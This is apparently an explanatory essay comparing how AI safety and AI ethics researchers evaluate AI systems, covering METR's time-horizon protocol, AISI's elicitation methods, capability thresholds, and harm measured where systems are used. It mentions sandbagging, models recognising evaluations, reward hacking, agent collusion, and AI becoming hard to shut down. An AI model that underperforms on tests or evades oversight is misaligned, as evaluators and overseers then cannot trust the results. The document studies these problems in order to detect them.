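# What AI evaluations should measure: the disagreement between AI safety and AI ethics

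## What are AI evaluations, and who disagrees about them?

An AI evaluation is a structured test or study of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what effects it has when people use it. Companies evaluate a model before they release it, government institutes test the most powerful models, and academics use evaluations to compare systems or to document harm. The results inform decisions about which systems to release, buy and regulate, so it matters what evaluators choose to measure. Two research communities disagree about that choice: AI safety researchers mostly want to know the most dangerous thing someone could make a model do, while AI ethics researchers mostly want to know whom a system harms once an organisation is using it.

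### What a score means

The most familiar kind of evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, such as a thousand exam questions with an answer key. Benchmarks let people compare one system with another. Other evaluations have no fixed items. In red-teaming, people play the attacker and try whatever might make a system misbehave. In an agentic evaluation, the system gets tools and a long task, and the evaluators record how far it gets. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, leaves red-teaming and agentic evaluations out of its best-practice document. It notes that agents raise additional problems, such as how to configure the software around the model. The document also leaves out how to interpret results, which is where many of the arguments start.

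The questions in an AI evaluation stand in for something more abstract, called a construct, such as mathematical ability, dangerous skill at hacking, or use of demeaning language. Validity is the extent to which evidence supports how people interpret and use a score. Suppose a model gets 90% on a set of school mathematics problems and its developer announces that it can reason mathematically. If the training data contained near-copies of the problems, the score partly reflects memory, so the benchmark measured a different construct from the one in the announcement. NIST, the US standards agency, uses mathematical reasoning as its example of this mismatch in a list of open questions in AI measurement.

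Technical people make complaints of this sort too. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. One, who works in industry, called the habit of scoring systems from 0 to 100 "totally arbitrary". Another admitted that their own work had taken a definition of bad output as given, when "the really hard part is actually defining what is a bad output". The interviewees volunteered, and most had some experience of research with human subjects, so they may be more sceptical of benchmarks than their colleagues.

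### Four things an evaluator could measure

A public benefits office might answer claimants' questions on its website with a general chatbot that anyone can subscribe to. Evaluators could study at least four things about this chatbot.

A chatbot's *capability* is what it can do at its best. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe capability as a performance ceiling, though they call this description crude. A capability evaluation might test whether the chatbot could write code that breaks into a hospital's network if a determined user pushed it. To find the ceiling, testers have to push the chatbot too, which they call elicitation.

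*Propensity* is what the system tends to do when nobody is trying to get a particular behavior from it. The chatbot may be able to say that it doesn't know a rule, but still guess most of the time.

Its *outputs in use* are the sentences it sends to claimants in this office, under this office's instructions, in reply to questions in the claimants' own words. Its *effects on people* include whether a claimant believes the answer, misses a deadline, or goes without money she is owed.

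Bo and colleagues give a good reason to distinguish an AI system's outputs from its effects. Researchers in explainable AI built tools to show why a model had reached a decision, assuming this would help people make better decisions. Later studies with users found that the explanations could make people rely on the model too much and decide worse, which nobody could have learned by inspecting the explanations. Standards bodies have begun to take an interest in effects as well. In August, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing the real-world impact and outcomes of AI systems.

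### Where the two communities came from

Bo and colleagues date the formation of both fields to the mid-2010s, though each has older roots.

AI safety started from a worry about machines that did not exist yet. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 of a "catastrophe" in which machines come to dominate their makers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed this into an argument about existential risk, which holds that a system far more capable than people, with goals that conflict with theirs, might end human control or human life. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning the philosophy into a technical agenda of five problems. These include reward hacking, where a system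 finds a way to score well without doing the job, and scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system whose work people can't easily check.

The AI safety community grew up largely outside universities. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, trace it to the idea of existential risk and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. They describe how its ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by working apart from academia, these researchers avoided its drawbacks and perhaps lost some of its strengths. The field still has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. To assemble a representative set of safety papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in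 *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had to gather many of them from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. They found some worries almost only in the safety papers, including catastrophic risk, hidden backdoors in models, collusion between AI agents, and models whose written reasoning doesn't match how they reached an answer.

AI ethics started from harm that had already happened. It draws on applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology, and it gained momentum when companies and public bodies began to use AI systems on people and the damage became visible. Its two main conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), both date from 2018. Typical subjects are racial disparity, facial recognition, software that manages workers, data that firms collected without consent,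 and automated decisions that the people affected can't challenge.

The two communities also look for different causes when an AI system fails. According to Roytburg and Miller, a safety researcher checks whether someone specified the objective wrongly, while an ethics researcher examines the institutions and history behind the system and asks whose interests the objective served.

The distinction between AI ethics and AI safety is rough. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) reports that Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who had just joined OpenAI to work on safety, admitted in 2022 that months earlier he had thought the two terms meant more or less the same thing. Häggström, a mathematician who sympathizes with the safety side, thinks the difference is mostly one of emphasis. He would also drop the common labels "near-term" for ethics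 and "long-term" for safety, because many experts now expect the systems that safety researchers fear to arrive within years.

It is hard to measure how many people belong to AI safety, AI ethics or both. Roytburg and Miller examined papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, yet 51% of the authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. The mixed label is broad, because it relies on keyword lists and a single ethics keyword among an author's safety papers is enough to qualify. Of the 93 researchers whom Bo and colleagues surveyed, 77 identified with more than one research area. But the options were technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative research, which don't correspond neatly to safety and ethics, and most respondents came through a conference meant to bring the two fields together. These figures suggest that many people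 have ties to both fields, even if they usually write with colleagues from one. Many people who evaluate AI systems for a living, for example in hospitals or software companies, would identify with neither.

### What counts as "AI safety"

Researchers also disagree about what "AI safety" covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish three usages. On the Safety Conception, AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including studies of biased hiring software. On the Catastrophic Conception, it deals only or mainly with disasters from future systems. On the Engineering Conception, it is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in designed systems and manages the risk.

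Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that people in the field often profess the broad view but work with a narrower one. They cite Wikipedia's entry on AI safety, which defines the field by accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that it is "particularly concerned with existential risks". They favor the broad usage because it explains what philosophical work on power-seeking machines has in common with statistical work on unusual inputs, which is otherwise hard to see. The engineering view, they argue, would exclude work that plainly belongs, such as proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. They also expect the broad usage to reduce harm, because the boundary of a field affects which research gets priority and which experts policymakers listen to.

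Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, make a different argument against the catastrophic reading. They argue that it excludes people who work on safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and provokes resistance to safety measures among those who doubt the existential risk. In their review of 383 papers, the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers rather than extinction. That result is partly due to their search method. They searched mainly databases of peer-reviewed work, up to November 2023, for words such as "safe", "robust" and "align". They acknowledge that this left out the forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place.

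Even the broad definition of AI safety would not cover all of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that questions about power and legitimacy, or about justice for people a system has already harmed, are often not questions about reducing harm. More important for evaluation, they acknowledge in a footnote that AI safety research, as they define it, assumes that a given outcome is harmful and that someone with enough information could measure whether it occurred. Much of AI ethics is a debate about those two assumptions.

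### One chatbot, two disagreements

In the benefits office example, a safety evaluator asks whether the chatbot could help an attacker. She gives it hacking tasks written by security specialists, tries as hard as she can to get it to succeed, and compares the result with a threshold, a level of ability at which experts have said the developer needs stronger safeguards. Her test has little to do with the office, because she is concerned with the most dangerous user, who is probably not a claimant.

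An ethics evaluator asks whether the chatbot misadvises claimants with limited English. To find out, he needs the office's rules, its instructions to the chatbot, and questions written the way claimants write them. Say a woman types that her husband "go away for work now". The chatbot takes this for a separation and tells her to claim as a single person, and a year later she has to pay the money back. Someone who describes the same situation in fluent English gets the right answer. If few claimants write as she does, such mistakes will barely change an average over all users.

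The evaluators disagree about whether to measure worst-case capability or contextual harm, which depends on where people use a system and on whom. Neither result can replace the other, and the same change to a model can improve one and worsen the other. For example, a weaker model would give the attacker less help but may well give the claimant worse advice.

They also disagree about who should define what they measure. There is a strong case for leaving this to experts on the hacking tasks, because few other people can tell whether a piece of code would work. It is less clear who should define a bad answer when the task is giving advice. A benefits lawyer might define it as one that misstates the rules. Claimants might also count a correct answer as bad if it sends them to a form they can't read or has so many fraud warnings that they give up. The same transcripts could then score very well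 under the lawyer's definition and poorly under the claimants', even if nobody miscounted.

The two disagreements are separate in principle. The lawyer could write the misadvice test alone, and hospital staff could tell a security team which systems patients can least do without. In practice, the disagreements tend to occur together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 comparison found that methods that involve the people concerned are almost entirely absent from safety research.

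Since 2024, researchers in both AI safety and AI ethics have been asking for more rigorous measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". But people who ask for rigor can want very different things measured. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that benchmarks help to shape what a model appears to be, and that evaluators should study models, people and institutions together. A security tester could agree with every complaint about sloppy benchmarks and build a much better test of hacking skill without studying how a benefits office uses AI. Have the calls for rigor changed what each side wants to measure, or only how carefully it measures what it already cared about?

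## Why do safety evaluators measure the worst case?

A security tester wants to know what the benefits chatbot's most dangerous user could do with it. Severe misuse takes only one person, so she learns little from how the chatbot treats everyone else. A summary of a million users' conversations will still look excellent even if one of those users got the help he needed to shut down a hospital's network.

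### From a threat to a safeguard

She starts with a threat model, which is an account of who could cause a harm, by which steps, and with what resources. In the hospital's case, a criminal with modest programming skills might get into the network through a known flaw, move from machine to machine until he reaches the patient records, then encrypt them and demand a ransom. The tester asks where he would get stuck without help. If he can write a convincing email but not the code that exploits the flaw, she needs to test whether the AI can write that code.

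A safety evaluator can't attack a real hospital to test whether a model could help with such an attack, so she builds tasks that stand in for it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, relies heavily on "capture the flag" exercises, in which testers hide a piece of text on a target computer and the model succeeds if it retrieves the text. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns that evaluators have to check such proxies with specialists. AISI also found that a model's performance can differ greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a poor result in one area doesn't show that the model is weak in the others. If the threat model involves a beginner, the test prompts should read like a beginner's, and could perhaps be taken from recordings of real beginners.

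After elicitation, the tester compares the model's best result with the capability threshold. AISI wants evaluators to decide in advance which results count as above the threshold. If the best result is above it, the developer might guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) more closely against theft, block dangerous requests, restrict access or hold back the release.

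A mistake at any step can invalidate the conclusion. If the criminal's real obstacle was finding someone to launder the ransom, even an excellent test of hacking skill will give the developer little information about how dangerous the criminal is.

### Which averages mislead

An attacker picks the kind of attack the model is best at helping with, rewords his requests when they fail, and tries as many times as he can. An average over ordinary users is therefore a poor measure of what he could get from the model.

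The other reason to look past the average is that some harms are irreversible. A developer can fix most faults after users complain, but nobody can undo an engineered pandemic. Reversibility is a matter of degree, and the claimant who has to repay a year of benefits may not find her harm very reversible, but the office can cancel her debt and correct the chatbot. When the first incident could be a catastrophe, the developer needs to know before release whether the model has the dangerous capability. To release the model without extra safeguards, the developer has to show that the capability is absent.

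Safety evaluators do, however, use averages over repeated attempts. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, defends the practice in an example evaluation protocol from March 2024. Most of its tasks were routine jobs that an AI system would have to do reliably to gather resources and become hard to shut down. A system that succeeds at each job 10% of the time has almost no chance of completing dozens in a row. Even with a 90% success rate per job, it would complete 24 in a row only about 8% of the time.

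For a task where one success is enough, such as building a biological weapon, METR would instead give the model perhaps ten times the budget and let it divide this among attempts. But METR didn't want a threshold based only on whether the model ever succeeded, because one lucky run could decide the result, and a developer could repeat the whole evaluation until it got the answer it wanted.

### METR's protocol of March 2024

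METR's protocol is out of date as a measure of current models, but it sets out the whole argument from tasks to safeguards, with numbers. Its threat model was an AI system that could carry out a substantial harmful project by itself. The threat didn't depend on the system having harmful goals, because a person could steal the weights and supply the goal.

METR sorted its tasks into levels by how long they take a skilled person. Each level covers tasks four times as long as those in the level below. The table combines METR's levels with the success rates of one of its hypothetical models.

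| Level | Time a person needs | Example of a task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | Answer a quick research question | 1 |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | Fix a small bug | 0.94 |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | Repair a problem on a Linux server | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | Make a phishing site with a login page and an email | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | Replicate a machine learning paper | 0.1 |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | Find duplicate payments across currencies and time zones | 0 |
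| 6 | 64–256 hours | Write a worm that turns a network into a botnet | 0 |

To score a model, the evaluator averages its attempts at each task, averages the tasks within each level, and adds up the level averages. Here the total, L, is 1 + 0.94 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.34. The formula H = 4^L / 60 converts L into a "horizon" of about 1.7 hours.

Under the formula, a model that completed every task up to level 2 and none beyond it would have L = 3 and a horizon of 64 minutes, almost exactly the boundary between levels 2 and 3. Real models fail at some easy tasks and complete some hard ones, and the formula puts the horizon where those failures and successes balance. This can go wrong, as in METR's example of a model that completes only 70% of the tasks lasting several minutes but 20% of the month-long ones. Its horizon works out at 2.8 hours, but METR tells evaluators to distrust that number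 because the pattern suggests a fault in the test.

A developer can't use a horizon to decide what to do without three further judgments. The first is risk tolerance, or how high a probability of catastrophe is acceptable. METR gave the example of less than a 1% chance over a developer's whole lifetime, which might mean less than 0.1% from the next few increases in scale. It noted that most industries tolerate far less, and it left the choice to a wider public. Second, the developer has to estimate how likely a model with a given horizon is to cause a catastrophe. Third, it has to raise the measured horizon to allow for what the model could do after more training or after months of effort by other people.

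METR didn't think it could defend any general rule for choosing safeguards based on a model's horizon. It offered only what it called a very conservative bound. If the horizon was below one hour, METR thought a risk of catastrophe above 0.1% was unlikely, even if the developer later scaled the model up fourfold. One hour corresponds to L of about 2.95, so the model in the table is over the bound. Its developer would need some other argument for its safety, although being over the bound doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

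The protocol also puts the burden of statistical doubt on the developer. For example, if the developer needs to be 95% confident that its model is below a threshold, but the margin of error includes that threshold, it can either run the tasks again or treat the model as above the threshold.

In the overview that accompanied the protocol, METR admits that the tasks were only loosely connected to particular threats and measured something more like a general ability to do professional engineering and research independently. Each of the top two levels had only one or two tasks.

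The protocol also left out a lot on purpose. METR named representational harm, such as perpetuating stereotypes, and societal harm, such as moral stagnation when AI reinforces existing views. It called these risks important, said that the protocol would miss them, and recommended separate evaluations. The same list of omissions includes a model that could help far more people create a pandemic. So METR set aside some catastrophes along with the harms that concern AI ethics, because it had built the tasks around a single kind of threat. (Which risks companies' own frameworks include is a separate question.)

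### Where measured horizons stand now

METR still reports horizons but calculates them differently, so a current figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.7 hours above. METR researchers proposed the new metric in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They time human experts on each task, then fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the humans took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

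The time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, though people often mistake it for how long the AI takes. The AI usually finishes much faster than a human does. Its chance of success also varies between tasks at its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

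In early 2026 the models began to get too capable for the test to measure well. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, was 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. To locate a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model can't do, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest ones in the suite. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This is a problem for worst-case evaluators, who care most about how high the true figure might be.

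METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Even allowing for the change of method, METR's one-hour bound is no longer reassuring about the leading models.

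The update also tested models on work that depends on judgment, and they did much worse. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Some critics think the horizons greatly overstate what models can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that evaluators favor tidy tasks with a clear right answer, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google imply much shorter horizons on real work. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the chart to predict when AI will take over research. It probably matters less for hacking, because an attacker can often tell at once whether he has got in.

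### How testers look for the ceiling

A model's score depends heavily on what the tester builds around it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. A later project gave the same model a new scaffold, meaning software that supplies tools and organizes the work into steps. With this scaffold, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. An evaluator who had compared the 5% with a safety threshold would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

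AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which aims to make elicitation more systematic, lists the usual techniques. Testers can write prompts that make the model plan or break a task into parts, or give it a command line, a programming environment or internet access. They can generate many answers and keep the best. They can also put the model in a scaffold, or have several copies criticize one another's work. AISI cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would.

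The protocol is a checklist for AISI's researchers. Before an experiment, they choose a baseline and a type of analysis, and run a pilot. They keep the tasks they practice on separate from the tasks they score, because otherwise they could tune the model to the test and overestimate its abilities. They record what failed as well as what worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. Much of the checklist covers craft, such as spotting a gross failure that a better tool would fix, or trying the promising prompting methods before giving up. AISI treats the more intuitive parts as norms that will change with experience.

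AISI says that how hard testers should try depends on the threat model. Attackers differ in how well they can apply these techniques, how much they know about the subject, and how much computing power they can pay for. "The worst case" therefore means the worst case given a particular kind of attacker. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably do better than amateurs but may not match a hostile state. Evaluators can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to train it further on dangerous tasks, but they lose these advantages if someone steals the weights.

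METR's 2024 rule of thumb was to ask whether another team could quickly and predictably raise the score. If a team inside an AI company spends a month and can't raise it much further, METR counts that as moderately good evidence that nobody else will without a large effort. Outside testers often get much less than a month. AISI and Apollo, another evaluation group, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). If testers have to wait for the public version, its safeguards may block the behavior they are trying to measure.

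### What fifty failures prove

Suppose a tester does all this, runs a hacking task 50 times, and the model fails every time. The model might still be able to do the task. A model with a true success rate of 6% would fail all 50 runs about 4.5% of the time, since 0.94^50 is roughly 0.045. The highest success rate she can't exclude at 95% confidence is about 5.8%, found by solving (1 − p)^50 = 0.05. Both calculations assume that the runs are independent.

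A 6% success rate is high if an attacker can keep trying. Even at 1%, he would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. A model with that 1% rate would pass the tester's 50-run check, with no successes, about 60% of the time. She could lower her bound to 1% with about 300 straight failures, or to 0.1% with about 3,000, but that many runs soon become unaffordable. METR recommended a computing budget of at least twice the cost of a person's labor on the task, so 3,000 full runs of a week-long task could cost the equivalent of 6,000 weeks of an expert's pay.

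The larger problem is that the bound applies only to the elicitation she tried, and more runs wouldn't fix that. With GPT-4 Turbo, thousands of extra runs under the original setup would have confirmed the 5% very precisely, but that figure would still have been wrong for anyone with a better scaffold. This is why Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do, but not upper bounds.

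Safety evaluators also worry about sandbagging, where a model recognizes a test and deliberately does badly. Testers can bring out a hidden skill by training the model further on examples, but they have no examples of a kind of attack that no human has discovered. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system check the model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. It also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" about anything that might make the results misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes both as grounds for more confidence, but adds that the approach needs considerable work to keep up with more capable models. The problem may be growing, according to Anthropic's account of its November model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*. Anthropic reports that, compared with other recent models, this one more often voices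 suspicion that it is being evaluated, and says that this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

So a claim that a system lacks a capability rests on a judgment that the testers tried hard enough to find it, in roughly the ways an attacker would. In *Early lessons*, AISI said it still had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a system as a well-motivated actor could. It considered the science too young for evaluators to certify any system as safe.

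### Thresholds in use in 2026

A company can take precautions before it knows whether a model has a dangerous capability, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. According to Reuters, OpenAI said on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached Critical, the level of hacking ability that calls for its strictest precautions, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. More than three weeks later, on September 1, it named Astra its first model at that level and said that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking capabilities.

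Anthropic has to make similar decisions about biology. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The evidence included an exercise in which teams of experts worked with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long review of Anthropic's safety documentation, the blogger Zvi agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic doesn't say what score would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because if a company decides what a result means after seeing it, outsiders can't tell whether the threshold constrained the decision.

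The newest case concerns AI research. Anthropic has a threshold for when AI doubles the pace of the company's progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two used to. In August, Anthropic judged the acceleration to be below this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed it by mid-July. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from the private version of the report, though most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned toward "not yet". Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's broader study of progress at Anthropic since October 2025 estimated the pace at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes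 2, so the estimate doesn't establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

On November 9 Anthropic published its assessment that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, which its policy allows, and did not claim to have observed the doubling in current ones. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. He adds that a developer might want to act on a forecast because, by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind those scores is already over.

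But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the risk. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, replied that publishing it would show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right, but the redactions leave the public relying on Anthropic for the test, the threshold and most of the data.

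It is also hard to say what the crossing changed. At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing, so the November 10 determination can't have prompted the delay.

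### Capability, risk and early warning

Anthropic's case also illustrates a basic objection to this kind of evaluation, that a capability alone does not establish a risk. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold in July and, in the same review, agreed that the catastrophic risk from its models was low. Whether a capability leads to harm depends on who has access, what they want, what else they need and how well the targets defend themselves. The hospital may have fixed the flaw, or the criminal may have an easier way in without AI. AISI acknowledges that factors outside an AI system make risk hard to assess by testing the system alone.

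Measured capability can overstate the danger a model poses, but it can also understate it if the tests fail to draw out everything the model can do. These errors don't reliably cancel out. A model could be more capable than its tests indicate and still less dangerous than the threshold implies, or the reverse.

Safety researchers reply, as METR did in 2024, that a threshold is an early warning. It should be set well below the level at which harm becomes likely, so that there is time to investigate after a model crosses it. METR often suggested responding with a pause to build better evaluations before paying for expensive safeguards against a danger that might not exist. On this view, a false alarm causes some delay but a missed one could lead to a great many deaths, so the test can be crude as long as it errs toward caution. That seems a reasonable way to use a crude test, but staying below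 the threshold doesn't show that a model is safe.

An early warning also requires the capability that triggers it to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can count on this. The two might appear together, for instance because one improvement in elicitation unlocks both, or the dangerous one might appear between scheduled tests. If the risk is misuse, a thorough evaluation before release could still catch the dangerous capability. But a model that acts against its developer's wishes could become dangerous during training or internal use, before that evaluation takes place.

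METR saw another weakness in its proposal. If the agreed response to an alarm is to write a better test, the developer will be under pressure to write one that its model passes. METR wanted independent experts, and the public where possible, to scrutinize the new tests and results.

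## Why do ethics researchers measure harm where systems are used?

The chatbot's wrong answer was only part of the reason the claimant has to repay a year of benefits. She acted on it because it came from the office's own website and she had nobody else to ask. The office then approved her claim as a single person without checking it, and took a year to notice the mistake. If a caseworker had phoned her in the first week, the same wrong answer would have taken a few minutes to correct.

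Ethics researchers generalize from cases like hers. They argue that harm arises from the combination of a system, the people who use it and an institution, so a test of the model alone can miss it.

One reason is that people rarely use a model on its own. Evaluators usually test a model through an API, a connection meant for other software, while claimants use it through a website whose owner has added instructions and perhaps a search tool. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), an audit of such differences, found that a model's output depended on how people accessed it and whether it could search the web. An office that relies on an accuracy figure measured through the API therefore can't be sure that its claimants get equally accurate answers.

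Harm can also occur when every part of a system works correctly. Suppose the chatbot correctly explains that people who are separated should claim as single. A woman whose husband works abroad takes "separated" to mean "living in different places", so she claims as single. The online form accepts her claim, and a year later the fraud software correctly flags it. An engineer who inspected each part on its own would find nothing to fix.

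Engineers who work on aircraft and nuclear reactors use a discipline called system safety, which treats safety as a result of how technical, human and organizational parts interact. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) applies the discipline's vocabulary to AI. An attribute is something an evaluator can observe, such as the share of answers that misstate the rules. A criterion is the limit on that attribute. A system that exceeds the limit is in a hazardous condition, which may or may not lead to harm. Harm is what people go through as a result, but most AI evaluations measure only the attribute.

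### Misinformation at three layers

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, all then at Google DeepMind, built a framework for evaluators on the same engineering tradition. It has three layers, each covering more of a system's surroundings than the last, and the paper uses misinformation as the example.

At the *capability* layer, evaluators study the system by itself. They can give it questions with known answers, count its false statements, and check whether it makes more of them in some languages or on some subjects. Weidinger and colleagues use "capability" more broadly than a security tester would, to cover anything an evaluator can learn from the system and its parts, including stereotypes in its output and private information in its training data.

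The second layer is *human interaction*, because a false statement misleads people only if they believe it. Evaluators run experiments with users or watch them at work. Whether people believe a false statement depends on who they are, where they encounter it, what medium it appears in and whether the application labels it as machine-made. Weidinger and colleagues cite research in which people believed false information more readily in video than in text. Some effects appear only after weeks or months of use, so they need longer studies.

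The third layer, *systemic impact*, covers the effects of millions of people using such systems. Misinformation might weaken public knowledge or trust in the news, but how much depends on factors such as fact-checking organizations and how people share information. An effect can be too small to detect in any one user and still matter across a country. Systemic impact is the hardest layer to study before release, when evaluators have to rely on forecasts and experience with similar technologies.

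Evidence from one layer of evaluation can reverse a conclusion drawn from another. For example, one chatbot might give false answers to 5% of questions but warn users so clearly that they believe only 20% of those false answers. Another might give false answers to 2% of questions but sound so official that users believe 90% of them. The first would mislead users on 1% of questions (0.05 × 0.2) and the second on 1.8% (0.02 × 0.9), even though the second would score higher on an accuracy benchmark.

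Findings about users can also improve tests of the model. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AI-written code that works but that users often misunderstand and misapply. A developer that learns this after release could add a test of code readability to its checks before the next release.

### How rare such evaluations were

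*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 evaluations that researchers and companies published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023. Most measured only a model's output. Citing this survey, Weidinger and Raji's group reported that fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations covered human interaction and fewer than 10% covered the wider context.

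Rauh and colleagues suggest some ordinary reasons for the gap. AI practitioners are familiar with automated benchmarks and like them. Companies mostly published capability results when they announced a model. Outsiders could also test a model through its API far more easily than inspect its training data or filters. The survey covered only publications in English.

Those percentages describe the field as it was three years ago. Rismani and colleagues published a later count, but their data is hardly more recent because their database search ended in August 2023. They collected 791 measures from 257 papers that set out to assess whether AI systems follow ethical principles. Of these measures, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% the output and 25.4% the interaction between users and output, with some in more than one category. The higher share for interaction doesn't show that the gap had closed,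 because Rismani and colleagues counted measures of ethical principles for all kinds of AI, while Rauh and colleagues counted safety evaluations of generative systems.

The count is awkward for AI ethics because it covers the field's own measures. Ethics researchers have argued for measuring harm in context more often than they have done it. Of the fairness measures, 87.5% assessed the model or its output, while researchers who measured trust nearly always studied users. Rismani and colleagues also found little guidance on how bad a score had to be before anyone should change the system, a question safety evaluators try to settle with thresholds.

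More recent work makes the same criticism but does not provide a comparable count. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) concludes that current safety benchmarks are not enough to support a claim that a system is safe to deploy, and calls for more work with real users and affected communities.

### What an average hides

Evaluators can learn more than an average shows, without visiting the places where a system is used, by comparing error rates between groups. Suppose 95% of the claimants write fluent English and get a wrong answer 1% of the time, while the other 5% have limited English and get one 21% of the time. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2%, which sounds acceptable. But if 10,000 claimants ask one question each, the 9,500 fluent writers get 95 wrong answers and the other 500 get 105, more than half the total.

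The average can even improve while those people's results get worse. If an update cuts the error rate for fluent writers from 1% to 0.5% but raises it to 25% for the rest, the overall rate falls to about 1.7%, and an office that watched only that rate would install the update.

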